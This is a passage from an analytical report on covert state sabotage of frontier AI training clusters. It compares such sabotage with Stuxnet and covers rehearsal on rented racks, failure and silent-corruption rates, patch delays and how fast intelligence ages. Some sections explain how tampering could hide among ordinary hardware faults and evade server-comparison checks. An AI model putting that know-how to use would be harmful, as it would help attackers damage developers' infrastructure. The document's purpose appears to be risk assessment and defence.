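The intrusion supports the view that private information is not necessarily secret. Engineers discuss their work in meetings and chat messages, so an intruder who could read them for months might learn which chips a training run uses, what has gone wrong with it and who is responsible for fixing it. Stuxnet's makers needed comparable facts about Natanz and probably had to work much harder to get them. Salary and job-offer records could also help a foreign agency decide whom to approach. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if a new startup could carry out this intrusion, China might not be far behind.

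It also supports the opposite view, because the systems a saboteur would need most were separate from the ones Cathedral entered. Messages about a model don't contain its training code, and knowing about a cluster doesn't let someone change it. Anthropic says its own software held up for days, while the software it had bought did not.

How strong that evidence is depends on how hard Cathedral tried. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so it may have stopped before looking for a way from the HR systems to the training systems. A state would keep looking, but its agents would have to avoid the monitoring that Anthropic says detected Cathedral, and for much longer than a few hours.

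Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, who called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. Anthropic had three kinds of chip and its own training code, but it bought its office software from vendors whose other customers may have the same flaws. As of late October, neither company had publicly named those vendors.

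## Rehearsing an attack on a copy

Cathedral could try its AI agents directly on Anthropic, but a state that wanted to sabotage a training run in secret would have to practice somewhere else first, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly did at Dimona. A faithful copy of a Natanz cascade required uranium gas, rare centrifuges and people who could keep them spinning, while fast16's makers needed little more than software licenses and a PC. Almost anyone can start building an AI test bed with rented chips and free software, but a training cluster is so large that any affordable copy leaves most of it out.

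### What a copy costs

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post for renting GPUs. In November 2026 the median for the newest generation was $5.45 per GPU-hour, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The previous generation, which includes Nvidia's H100, cost $1.60. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that rental prices kept rising through 2026 even though the prices AI companies charge their users fell.

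Nvidia's current large systems pack 72 GPUs into one rack. At the November median, renting 72 of the newest GPUs for 30 days costs, in dollars,

$$72 \times 5.45 \times 24 \times 30 \approx 283{,}000.$$

A real rack probably costs more, because the median includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The same month costs about $83,000 with H100s and similar chips.

Buying a rack is a bigger commitment. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated that a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation, costs about $9.1 million (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). GPUs make up $3.96 million of that, at about $55,000 each, and memory and storage another $3.2 million. Bernstein thought the widely quoted price of $8 million was based on outdated memory prices. Other analysts put a Rubin rack at $6 million to $9 million and a rack of the older Blackwell Ultra at about $4 million (MPAK, 2026, *ИИ-стойка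 Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*). They expect the coming Rubin Ultra rack to cost about $21 million, including $1.5 million for memory (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*).

Any government with a serious cyber program can afford one rack. But the largest training clusters have 100,000 GPUs or more, and one rack is

$$\frac{72}{100{,}000} = 0.072\%$$

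of such a cluster. A full copy would take about 1,389 racks. At Bernstein's price they would cost $12.6 billion, before the buildings, and at 220 kilowatts each they would draw about 306 megawatts. Renting 100,000 GPUs at the November median would cost about $545,000 an hour, or $13 million a day.

Besides money, an attacker would need to find enough GPUs to rent. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Supply may have eased since then, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers. That helps an attacker who wants a few hundred GPUs, but one who wants 100,000 would have to ask one of the handful of companies that own that many, and several of those are the likely targets.

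### What one rack can reproduce

A rack runs the same driver, CUDA, containers and PyTorch as the big cluster. An attacker could use it to find out whether a program runs, whether it crashes the machine and what it does to a calculation. Small test beds are good enough to answer some of the developers' own questions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta changed the way its training runs recover from failures. To find out whether the change would make the finished model worse, Meta tested it on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

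But a rack is a worse sample of a training cluster than a cascade was of Natanz. A cascade of 164 centrifuges was less than 2 percent of the 8,692 machines installed in November 2009, but it was largely self-contained, and the plant was made up of many near-copies of it. An attack that broke rotors in one cascade would probably have broken them in the others. All 100,000 GPUs in a training run work on one model, so a single rack is only part of a self-contained unit.

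Much of the difference between a rack and a full cluster is in the network. A rack's 72 GPUs exchange data over short, fast links, while data in Meta's cluster also has to cross between zones and between buildings. The machines could send 2.8 times as much data as those longer routes can carry, and the routes become congested when thousands of GPUs use them at once. Other problems also grow with size. For example, Meta's version of NCCL takes 17 seconds to set up its connections on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

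Even Meta cannot test at full scale as often as it would like. Salpekar and colleagues write that regular tests on 100,000 GPUs are "not practical" and that tests on fewer may miss problems that occur only at large scale. They ran one recovery experiment with 98,000 GPUs, but lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to average out noise in their measurements of start-up time.

They partly solved this by imitating the cluster on ordinary processors, which are much more plentiful. The emulator runs the real training program but replaces the GPU parts with stand-ins that skip most of the arithmetic. It exposed a serious delay in the step where groups of GPUs agree on which of them are healthy, which took 9 seconds at a scale of 100,000. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later showed the same delay as the emulator.

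An attacker could also build an emulator, much more cheaply than a cluster. But Meta's emulator was accurate because Meta ran its own training software on it. An outsider would have to guess at that software, and the emulator cannot find problems in code that runs on the GPUs.

### Power that rises and falls together

The chips in a training run calculate together and then exchange data together. They draw nearly full power while they calculate and much less during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these swings in power can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts and grow with the number of GPUs in the job. The swings can strain a data center's electrical equipment and the power grid.

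One rack shows these swings on a small scale. An H100's power falls by 80 percent almost instantly when the exchange begins, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If a whole 220-kilowatt rack did the same, its power would drop by 176 kilowatts, which would barely affect a building's supply. If 1,389 racks did it in step, the drop would be about 244 megawatts. That is a rough upper figure, because some equipment in a rack keeps running during the exchange. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that the surge starts in the rack and reaches the substation because the racks work in lockstep. Running a finished model to answer users' questions does not cause similar swings, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), so an attacker who rented a busy rack for that would not see them.

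A rented rack also would not show how the target handles power swings, because operators use different methods. Choukse and colleagues compare software that gives idle chips extra work, limits built into the GPU's firmware, and energy storage in the rack. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says there is no single standard method. Oracle chose software partly because the power-smoothing parts in some newer Nvidia racks wear out in one to two years. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes operators who also wrote their own software, and who rejected one version because it would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. Two clusters built from identical racks can therefore have quite different power behavior.

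### How often parts fail

Large clusters break down constantly, even when each part is reliable. If a part lasts $M$ hours on average and a cluster has $N$ of them, the average time between failures is

$$T = \frac{M}{N}.$$

*MCCL* (2026) gives the example of the links between network cards and switches. If each link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a failure about every 26 minutes. With 72 links, one fails about every 25 days, so an attacker could rent a rack for a month and see only one such failure.

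| | One rack of 72 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at the November 2026 median | About $390 an hour | About $545,000 an hour |
| Purchase at Bernstein's estimate | $9.1 million | $12.6 billion |
| Power drop when GPUs start to exchange data | Up to 0.18 megawatts | Up to 244 megawatts |
| Time between link failures, if a link lasts five years | 25 days | 26 minutes |
| Longest route for data | Within the rack | Between buildings |

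The best-known measured interruption rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. That is about nine a day at the eight GPUs per server usual for the H100 generation. The job was about twice the size of the Llama 3 run but was interrupted only slightly more often, so its rate per server was roughly 40 percent lower.

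Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of about one every 30 minutes. Scaling up Meta's rate for 32,000 GPUs proportionally gives one every 50 minutes. Either failures increase faster than the number of GPUs or the figures measure different things. In both cases, an outsider could not estimate a large cluster's normal fault rate very accurately by watching a small one.

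The failure rate also changes as a cluster ages and its staff learn to run it. *SIGMA* (2025) reports on jobs that used 1,440 to 2,048 AI chips of a new type. The longest run without a failure was 24 hours in March, 26 hours in May and 80 hours in July, after the operators had automated much of the work of finding and replacing faulty machines.

### Wrong results without an error message

Most hardware faults stop the machine or produce an error report, but in silent data corruption a chip returns a wrong result with no sign of a fault. Google, Meta and Alibaba have all found it in their data centers, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites figures showing that it caused six of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. The paper adds that the heavy load of training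 can expose chip defects that factory tests missed.

In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions, or 5.5 percent. This is a larger share than in the Llama 3 run, but the category is also wider, since it includes easily noticed errors, such as a calculation that returns something that isn't a number. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

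A faulty server can leave only a small trace. In one case, 32 neighboring weights in a model with 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed with diagnostic tools that it was faulty. They also built a test that runs exactly the same short piece of training on many servers and compares the saved results. Any server with a different result is suspect.

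Silent corruption is the ordinary fault that most resembles what fast16 did, and an engineer who found wrong numbers in a training run would reasonably suspect a bad chip first. Meta's test is good at identifying bad chips, but it compares servers with each other, so it would miss software that had been tampered with on every server. Engineers would still have a clue, because replacing the suspect servers would not fix the problem.

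### Sabotage among ordinary faults

Natanz shows that people can get used to frequent equipment failures. Its control screens marked a centrifuge with a gray dot when the protection system had cut it off, and gray dots appear even in official press photographs from 2008. Langner writes that Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so it accepted constant breakages.

An attacker could also hide sabotage among a large AI cluster's many ordinary faults. One failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day. If failures happen at random, the daily count typically varies by about $\sqrt{80}$, or nine, so a handful of extra failures would not stand out in the total.

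A handful would not do much harm either. If a cluster fails every $T$ minutes and each failure stops training for $s$ minutes, the share of time that remains for training is about

$$1 - \frac{s}{T}.$$

With Meta's older method, a failure at this scale stopped the whole job for 10 minutes, leaving 44 percent of the time for training. With the newer method, only the affected group of GPUs drops out and the stall lasts 3 minutes. Meta reports that this leaves about 80 percent of the time for training. Five additional failures a day would take away 15 minutes of training. To cut training to half the time, a saboteur would have to raise the failure rate to one every 6 minutes, or 240 a day, and engineers would certainly notice that it had tripled.

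They look at causes as well as totals. Meta's monitoring tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and takes less than 5 seconds to identify the machine holding up the others. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job, most often through faulty GPU memory. Meta left only seven of the 678 interruptions unexplained, so a new kind of failure with no obvious cause would stand out.

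But a label does not always explain a failure. Meta attributed 61 interruptions to timeouts, meaning that an exchange of data took too long, which could happen for many reasons. Another 48 were software bugs. The tool is designed to find the machine to remove, not to determine whether somebody interfered with it. Slow parts are harder to catch than failed ones. *MCCL* describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working below its normal speed and can slow a training run for thousands of steps.

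Checkpoints limit the damage from a crash. Meta's newer system saves the full state of the model every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so restarting the whole job would lose at most about 33 minutes of work. A crash usually loses less, because a failed group can copy the current state from a healthy one.

Checkpoints help less against silent corruption, because every copy saved after it began contains the damage. Developers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the first wrong result, if they still have one, and they lose all the training since then. Three days of unnoticed corruption on 100,000 GPUs would waste about $39 million at the November rental price. The delay would still be far short of Delaney's six months, unless the developer could no longer tell which checkpoints were good. A cluster recovers more easily than Natanz did, because corrupted training wastes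 time and electricity but leaves the chips usable, while Natanz's broken centrifuges stayed broken.

### What no copy shows

Rehearsing on a rack would not reveal the target's settings. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta settled on 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and treats a machine as failed after 60 seconds of silence. Meta chose to publish those numbers, and it can change them for the next run. Other developers may not have published theirs.

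A rack could show an attacker that a calculation comes out wrong, but not how the target monitors its systems, which determines how soon the target would notice and so how long the operation lasts. Stuxnet's makers had to know what the operators at Natanz expected to see on their screens. Someone sabotaging an AI project would similarly need to know which measurements engineers watch during training, which alarms they have learned to ignore and how often they evaluate the unfinished model.

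People's reactions are even harder to copy. After a strange result, one team might replace a server and carry on, while another might stop the run and call in its security staff. Guo and Tomlinson's draft treats personnel, the supply chain, the building, and its power and cooling controls as separate parts of data center security, and a rented rack doesn't include the target's version of any of them. Bernstein estimates that the largest data centers need only 8 to 10 employees on site, so the people whose reactions matter most may work far away.

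The effect on the odds is easy to state. Let $r$ be the chance that the tool works on a system like the copy, and $m$ the chance that the real cluster matches the copy in every respect that matters. If a mismatch is fatal, the chance of success is

$$m \times r.$$

With $r = 95\%$ and $m = 50\%$, the attack has about a 48 percent chance of success. Further rehearsals can raise $r$ almost to 100 percent, but the attacker still has only an even chance. Raising $m$ takes intelligence from inside the target. A crude tool needs a less exact match, which is one reason to expect crude attacks, but developers are also best prepared for those.

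### Would leaders trust it?

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed a related problem in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez about whether AI could help a state destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces. They argued that leaders could hardly ever be confident that a first strike or a malware campaign would work, because nobody can test one against the real target beforehand. A president told that a new system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon might reasonably doubt it.

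The argument is weaker for sabotage of AI projects, because failure would usually harm the attacker less. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike would need to be nearly certain of success, because one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A government might well accept even odds of success in a covert operation against a training run if it thought the victim would not discover the operation or could not prove who was responsible.

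Under MAIM, deterrence depends on rivals believing that sabotage would work, and a secret test on a rented rack gives them no reason to believe it. A government could announce that it has a sabotage tool, but it could not demonstrate the tool on a real cluster without carrying out the attack it was threatening.

### Defenders can rehearse too

Developers and their suppliers practice on the same equipment as attackers, and they have better access to it. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a visit to a previously undisclosed laboratory near Nvidia's headquarters, where Vera Rubin racks were running OpenAI's workloads. An attacker who bought the same rack would have to guess what OpenAI runs on it.

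Meta tested its monitoring tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures across dozens of training jobs. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and narrowed the rest to a short list. Each job used only hundreds of GPUs, so Meta, like an outsider, was testing at a smaller scale than the full cluster. But Meta can also check its tools against every real failure on that cluster at no extra cost, which an outsider can't do.

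These exercises are mostly about accidents. Meta's 1,500 failures all made a training job hang, which is easy to notice. They did not test whether engineers would recognize tampering that left the job running with slightly wrong numbers. A developer could also rehearse that kind of tampering, using its own code and settings on a small cluster, to see how quickly its staff would stop blaming faulty hardware and which checkpoint they would go back to.

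## How fast hardware and software change

A copy of a cluster is useful to an attacker only while the real cluster resembles it. Iran kept one cascade layout at Natanz for about six years, while fast16's makers had to write rules for at least nine builds of their two target programs. Nvidia and the PyTorch project publish their release dates, so anyone can measure how often the standard parts of an AI cluster change. It is harder to tell how often a particular cluster changes, because its operators skip some releases and delay others.

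### GPU generations

Nvidia introduced its Volta data center GPU in 2017, Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. Rubin follows in 2026. Nvidia has announced Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a generation called Feynman for 2028. It also sells improved chips within a generation, such as the Blackwell B300. Nvidia therefore releases a new generation about every two years and some new chip almost every year.

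Software for a new chip generation comes out before most customers can get the hardware. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* describes preview support for Rubin, offered so that developers could start moving their programs before the chip's general release. An attacker can use the same preview to study how programs for Rubin work. But OpenAI's workloads were already running on Rubin racks in Nvidia's laboratory, so the largest customers get to know a new chip earlier than someone who has to wait to rent one.

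The same software can work correctly on one GPU generation and incorrectly on the next. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* fixed four accidental bugs in cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix arithmetic, that could produce wrong answers under particular settings. One affected only Hopper chips, two affected only the B300 and Rubin, and the fourth affected several generations. Someone who rehearsed sabotage on rented H100s, which are Hopper chips, would therefore learn only part of what the same code does on a B300.

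### How long GPUs stay in service

Companies that buy GPUs spread the cost over the chips' expected useful life, which they publish in their accounts. Alphabet and Microsoft raised their estimates for servers from four years to six in their 2023 financial years. At the start of 2025, Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of change in AI. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the chips are useful for only two or three years.

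The dispute is mostly about profits. Bernstein estimates that a Rubin GPU costs $55,000, which is about $9,200 a year if spread over six years and $13,750 if spread over four. A company that assumes the longer life reports a higher profit for now, so it has a motive to be optimistic. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he had a motive to be pessimistic.

Even the correct figure would not show how long a GPU stays in a frontier training cluster. A chip that is too slow for the next large model can still run finished models or train small ones. In November 2026, four years after the H100 went on sale, customers were still renting chips of its generation, at less than a third of the price of the newest. In the extreme case of Volta, owners of the V100 could still install a compatible version of PyTorch almost nine years after Nvidia introduced the chip, according to the release notes for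 *pypi torch 2.11.0*, planned for March 2026. Hardly anyone would choose a V100 for a frontier model, so a long service life keeps an attacker's information accurate for the less important machines.

Large sites also mix chip generations. Elon Musk wrote in July 2025 that xAI's first Colossus cluster had 230,000 GPUs for training, including 30,000 newer GB200s. Chips that work in lockstep wait for the slowest one, so developers usually prefer to use one type of chip for a large run. A spy who learned only that xAI had bought GB200s would not know whether they were training its most important model.

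Operators rarely replace everything at once. They add a building of new chips, keep the old one and move work between them. An attacker's knowledge of the old building may stay accurate for years after the important work has moved elsewhere.

### Releases in the past year

CUDA had at least ten releases in the year from 4 December 2025, an average of about one every five weeks. Nvidia dates version 13.1 to that day, and it released 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 during 2026. It also released at least two updates each to 13.1 and 13.2, and at least one each to 13.3 and 13.4. Nvidia has released three or four numbered versions every year since 2020.

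NCCL changed almost as often. Nvidia (2025) released version 2.28.7 on 21 October 2025. Its archive, *NCCL Release 2*, lists six later versions, the last of them 2.30.7, but omits Nvidia's *NCCL Release 2.30.4* and the newer *NCCL Release 2.31.2*. That makes at least eight releases after 2.28.7 in a little over thirteen months, or about one every seven weeks.

PyTorch is releasing new versions more often. The PyTorch Foundation (2026), which runs the project, counted four major releases in 2025. In 2026 PyTorch released version 2.10 on 21 January and planned the next three versions for 18 March, 13 May and 8 July. It released version 2.14 on 2 September (PyTorch, 2026). These dates are eight weeks apart.

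| Software | Releases counted | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | At least 10 | December 2025 to December 2026 | 5 weeks |
| NCCL | At least 8 after 2.28.7 | October 2025 to December 2026 | 7 weeks |
| PyTorch | 5 | January to September 2026 | 8 weeks |

Some of these releases contain a lot of new code. PyTorch (2026) counted 3,328 commits, or recorded changes, in version 2.13, and the next version had 2,995. Together that is 6,323 changes over about 16 weeks:

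$$\frac{6{,}323}{112\ \text{days}} \approx 56\ \text{a day}.$$

Most of these changes have nothing to do with training large models, and a good part of the PyTorch 2.14 announcement is about Apple laptops. But some would directly affect what an attacker expects. PyTorch's compiler now overlaps data exchange with calculation by default, so a training step may take a different time after an update even if the developer has not changed the model's code. Nvidia's NCCL 2.31.2 also has a new method for estimating the fastest way to exchange data, and it turns on a new group of exchange programs by default on Blackwell chips. An attacker who had measured the timing of normal training on the older versions would have to measure it again.

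Version 2.14 also lets a group of processes reorganize itself after a machine fails, without restarting the whole job. Meta had already changed its own training to survive such failures, and Meta engineers wrote much of the new PyTorch code. A practice that only one company used in 2025 is therefore becoming available to everyone who downloads PyTorch. This helps outsiders understand Meta a little better and makes other clusters more resistant to crashes.

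An attacker can see these changes coming. PyTorch develops in public and announces its schedule weeks ahead. For version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) planned to separate the release code from ongoing development on 10 August, about three weeks before release, and anyone could read that code from then on. An outsider can follow the standard software almost as closely as its developers can, but can't see which version a given company has installed.

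### Why clusters change more slowly than the software

Operators would find it very hard to adopt ten CUDA releases in a year, and Nvidia has designed the software so that they don't have to. A program compiled with one version of CUDA keeps working on later drivers. A program built with any CUDA 13 version also runs on older drivers, back to branch 580, which matches CUDA 13.0, though the latest features need a later driver. CUDA 13.0 came out in August 2025, so an operator could have kept branch 580 through every CUDA release of 2026.

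The promise goes back much further for old programs. In the latest update, Nvidia fixed misleading error messages that could appear when its newest driver ran programs built with CUDA versions as old as 11.2, which dates from December 2020. Some customers evidently still run such programs, since Nvidia would otherwise have had little reason to fix the messages.

Nvidia also gives some driver branches long-term support, with fixes for three years. A cluster on one of these gets security fixes without switching to a newer branch. These fixes remove particular flaws an attacker could exploit but leave most of the surrounding code recognizable.

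PyTorch adds its own delay. Its standard installation moved to CUDA 13.0, then seven months old, with version 2.11, planned for March 2026. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* treated 13.2 as experimental and dropped CUDA 12.8, from January 2025, but kept 12.6, from August 2024, for older GPUs. A user who follows the defaults therefore changes CUDA much less often than Nvidia releases it, and someone with old hardware may not change it for two years or more.

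These protections are weakest for the newest features. PyTorch marks most of the features in the 2.14 announcement as "API Unstable", which means the way programmers call them may change. Nvidia told users of one new group of NCCL functions that they had to recompile their programs to work with version 2.30.4. Frontier developers are the most likely to want such features, because a few percent more speed is worth a great deal on 100,000 GPUs, so their clusters probably change faster than an ordinary company's.

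The custom parts of a cluster may last longer than the standard parts, which would keep knowledge of them useful for longer to anyone who manages to get it. OpenAI's MRC network protocol took two years to develop, so the company is unlikely to replace it every few weeks. Suppliers are also making it easier for customers to keep private code while updating everything around it. NCCL 2.31.2 has a field that companies can define for their own modified versions, and PyTorch 2.14 lets an outside communications library register itself without changes to PyTorch.

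The layers also change separately. Nvidia stopped bundling its driver with CUDA on Linux with version 13.4, and since 9 March 2026 it has published urgent cuBLAS repairs apart from the main releases, as it explains in Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2*. If an operator could freely combine every version from the counts above, there would be

$$5 \times 10 \times 8 = 400$$

combinations of PyTorch, CUDA and NCCL. Many would not work together, and most clusters will use one of a few common sets. A tool that interferes only with NCCL would not depend much on the PyTorch version either. Still, a payload that relied on details in all three layers would face a far larger problem than fast16's nine or ten builds.

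### Version pinning during a training run

Developers usually keep software at fixed versions while they train a model, a practice called version pinning. They build a container with the exact versions they have tested and run it on every machine. If a result changes, they can rule out a new library as the cause.

The cuBLAS faults show why pinning makes sense. Three of the four that Nvidia repaired in 13.4 Update 1 had arrived with releases in 2026, so an operator who had stayed on CUDA 13.1 would have avoided them. But 13.1 had critical faults of its own, which could cause wrong results or make a program hang, and Nvidia repaired these in *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2*. A careful team therefore reads the release notes, tests the repair on a small number of GPUs and compares the results before deciding whether to update.

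At the past year's rates, Nvidia and PyTorch would publish two or three CUDA releases and one or two each of NCCL and PyTorch during a 90-day run. A run with pinned versions would install none of them, so facts about its software that were true in the first week would probably still be true in the last. But the attacker would have to learn those facts after the developer had chosen the versions, and the next run might use different ones.

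A cluster keeps changing during training even when its software versions are pinned. Operators replace broken machines, restart switches and adjust network settings. Developers may also change the learning rate, the data or their own training code. A list of version numbers would not show these changes.

### Delays in patching

A flaw can last a long time because nobody has found it, the supplier has not repaired it, or operators have not installed the repair. The cuBLAS fault that affected several generations gives an estimate of how long the first two delays can last together. It arrived with CUDA 12.6 Update 2, which Nvidia dates to 30 September 2024. According to Nvidia (2026), CUDA 13.4 still had the fault and was still a preview on 17 July 2026. The next update repaired it, so the fault lasted more than 21 months.

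Almost all of the delay seems to have come before anyone noticed the fault. Nvidia did not list it among the known problems of CUDA 13.3 Update 1, but listed it for 13.4 with a workaround and fixed it in the next update. The fault produced wrong numbers only under an unusual combination of settings, so most users never encountered it. Although it was not a security hole, it shows that a mistake in one of the most heavily used AI libraries can go unnoticed for nearly two years. Nvidia released at least a dozen versions of CUDA in that time.

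The third delay is the hardest to measure, because AI developers seldom disclose when they install a patch. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments were vulnerable to the Container Toolkit flaw. That estimate dates from the month Nvidia published the patch, so it shows how many environments needed the patch but not how quickly they got it. Verizon estimated in 2024 that companies in general took about 55 days to patch half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using.

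An AI cluster might do better than that because it has expert staff, one owner and much the same software on every machine. It might do worse because its staff may not want to disturb a run that is going well. They have more reason to fear that the repair will change the numerical results or introduce a new fault, as three of the 2026 CUDA releases did, than to worry about the cost of stopping. An hour without the GPUs costs much less than three days of corrupted training.

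As a compromise, a developer could divide a run into separate groups of GPUs, as Meta did, and update one group at a time while the rest continued. But the groups would then run different software for a while, and small differences in their results could be hard to tell from a fault.

### Bugs and design features

A patch removes a flaw only if the supplier is willing to change the product. Langner's distinction between bugs and features explains why some weaknesses disappear within months and others survive for years. A bug is a mistake, so users lose nothing when it is fixed and only have to install the update. A design feature works as its makers intended, but an attacker uses it for something else. If the supplier removes it, customers lose something they need.

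Stuxnet used both bugs and features. Its later version exploited bugs in Windows, which Microsoft quickly fixed once they became public. Against the Siemens controllers, it used ordinary functions that Langner considers worse weaknesses than any bug. An attacker who relies on a feature can be fairly sure it will still be there after a long preparation, even if another attacker's use of it has become public.

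AI software has examples of both. The earlier Container Toolkit flaw was a bug, since programs aren't supposed to escape their containers. Nvidia fixed it in September 2024, but the fix could be bypassed until the company released version 1.17.4 in February 2025. An attacker whose operation relied on the flaw would have had to redo that part of the work for any cluster with the second fix.

PyTorch saves and sends Python objects using Python's standard packing method, which by design lets a package include instructions that run when another program unpacks it. This is convenient for researchers, who can save or send almost anything without writing special code, but it is dangerous if the package comes from somebody untrustworthy. In 2022 PyTorch introduced a restricted way of loading saved files that accepts little beyond a model's numbers, and in 2025 it made that the default. It did not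 offer the same restriction for objects that training processes send one another until version 2.14, in September 2026, and teams have to turn it on.

The change took about four years and is not complete, although everybody involved knew about the problem. PyTorch could not ban the old method outright, because many programs relied on it. The risk is also smaller inside a closed cluster, since an attacker who can send messages between training processes has already got past most of the defenses. That makes it easy for a busy team to leave the setting alone.

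The distinction between bugs and design features is less useful for predicting how long an undiscovered flaw will last. The cuBLAS fault was clearly a bug, and it survived for more than 21 months. ShadowMQ also went unnoticed in public code. Bugs get fixed quickly only once somebody reports them, and a government that finds one may keep it secret. A secret bug still carries a risk for the attacker that a design feature does not, because a stranger may find and report it at any time, or a programmer may remove it by accident, as happened to the Ollama attack before the Berlin contest.

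### Power and cooling controls

The equipment that runs a building's power and cooling changes much more slowly. Langner estimates that industrial operators take around ten years to adopt new control technology, because they wait until others have shown that it works. A faulty update to a controller can damage machinery or stop a whole plant, and the owner gains little from a newer model if the old one still works.

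Langner gives the ten-year figure as an industry rule of thumb, in an argument about where the design of Natanz came from. His dates for the plant only partly fit it. The specification for PROFIBUS, the small network that connects controllers to valves and motors, came out in 1993, and Iran used it about ten years later. Siemens introduced the larger of the two controllers at Natanz in 1999, and Iran probably designed its pressure system around it between 2003 and 2006, four to seven years later. Even four years is slow by the standards of AI chips. When Langner wrote in 2013, that controller was 14 years old, and he still described it as top of the line. At two years a generation, Nvidia goes through seven generations of GPU in 14 years.

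Repairs are also slow, as Siemens' were after Stuxnet. Langner expected that even after an open attack, the owners of similar plants might need well over a year to protect them, which would give the attacker time to strike again. Design changes take even longer. In 2013, twenty years after PROFIBUS appeared, he noted that Ethernet was gradually replacing networks like it in new plants, and that this made the equipment easier to attack.

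Many AI data centers are new, so their controllers are likely to be recent models with modern network connections. If the owners behave like other industrial operators, they will keep those controllers for a long time. A controller installed in 2026 and kept for ten years would outlast about five generations of GPU. An attacker who had studied its make and settings might find them unchanged even after the computing hall had changed almost completely. Intelligence about the controllers would age more like the intelligence on Natanz than intelligence about anything else in the data center would.

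Denser chips may shorten those periods. A rack that draws 220 kilowatts needs far more cooling than racks did a few years ago, so an owner who wants the newest GPUs may have to rebuild the pipes, pumps and power supply or put up another building. Owners also replace some power equipment sooner, because it sits inside the rack or, like the power-smoothing parts that Oracle avoided, wears out faster. Operators who manage power swings with software can rewrite that software at any time. The slow pace applies best to the parts that serve the whole building, such as the chillers and the main electrical supply.

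These parts are also the least similar from one site to another. Two data centers may use the same brand of controller but connect it to different pumps in a different order, just as Iran's valves differed from Pakistan's. Shared GPUs and software would not help an attacker work out these differences. The attacker would need the site's plan, which would stay accurate for much longer than any fact about the cluster's software.

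This table gives typical intervals. A developer can replace hardware or software sooner, and a run with pinned software versions can keep them in use for longer than the release dates suggest.

| Item of knowledge | Typical time before it changes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Newest Nvidia GPU generation | About 2 years, with improved chips in between | Nvidia's launch dates |
| GPUs that a company owns | 4 to 6 years by most company estimates, 2 to 3 by Burry's | Company accounts |
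| Newest CUDA release | 5 weeks, counting updates | Nvidia |
| Newest NCCL release | 7 weeks | Nvidia |
| Newest PyTorch release | 8 weeks | PyTorch |
| GPU driver branch that runs CUDA 13 programs | A year or more | Nvidia |
| Software versions inside a pinned run | Weeks or months, until the run ends | Common practice |
| Known bug in CUDA's libraries | Until the next update, plus the time operators take to install it | Nvidia |
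| Unnoticed bug in CUDA's libraries | More than 21 months in one case | Nvidia |
| Design feature of PyTorch | 4 years or more | PyTorch |
| Power and cooling controls of the building | Around 10 years | Langner, for industrial control in general |

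## How long intelligence about a target stays useful

An attacker relies on facts collected earlier, and some of them may be false by the day of the attack. The risk grows with the age of the information and the number of facts the payload depends on. A simple probability model shows how quickly the chance of them all still being true can fall.

### A survival model

A survival function gives the probability that some event has not happened by a certain time. Engineers use it for the failure of machine parts, and *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies it to the repair of published software flaws. For an attacker, the event is a change that makes a fact about the target false. Suppose a fact lasts $\tau$ months on average and is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it still holds after $t$ months is $e^{-t/\tau}$. If an operation needs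 several facts and they change independently, the chances multiply:

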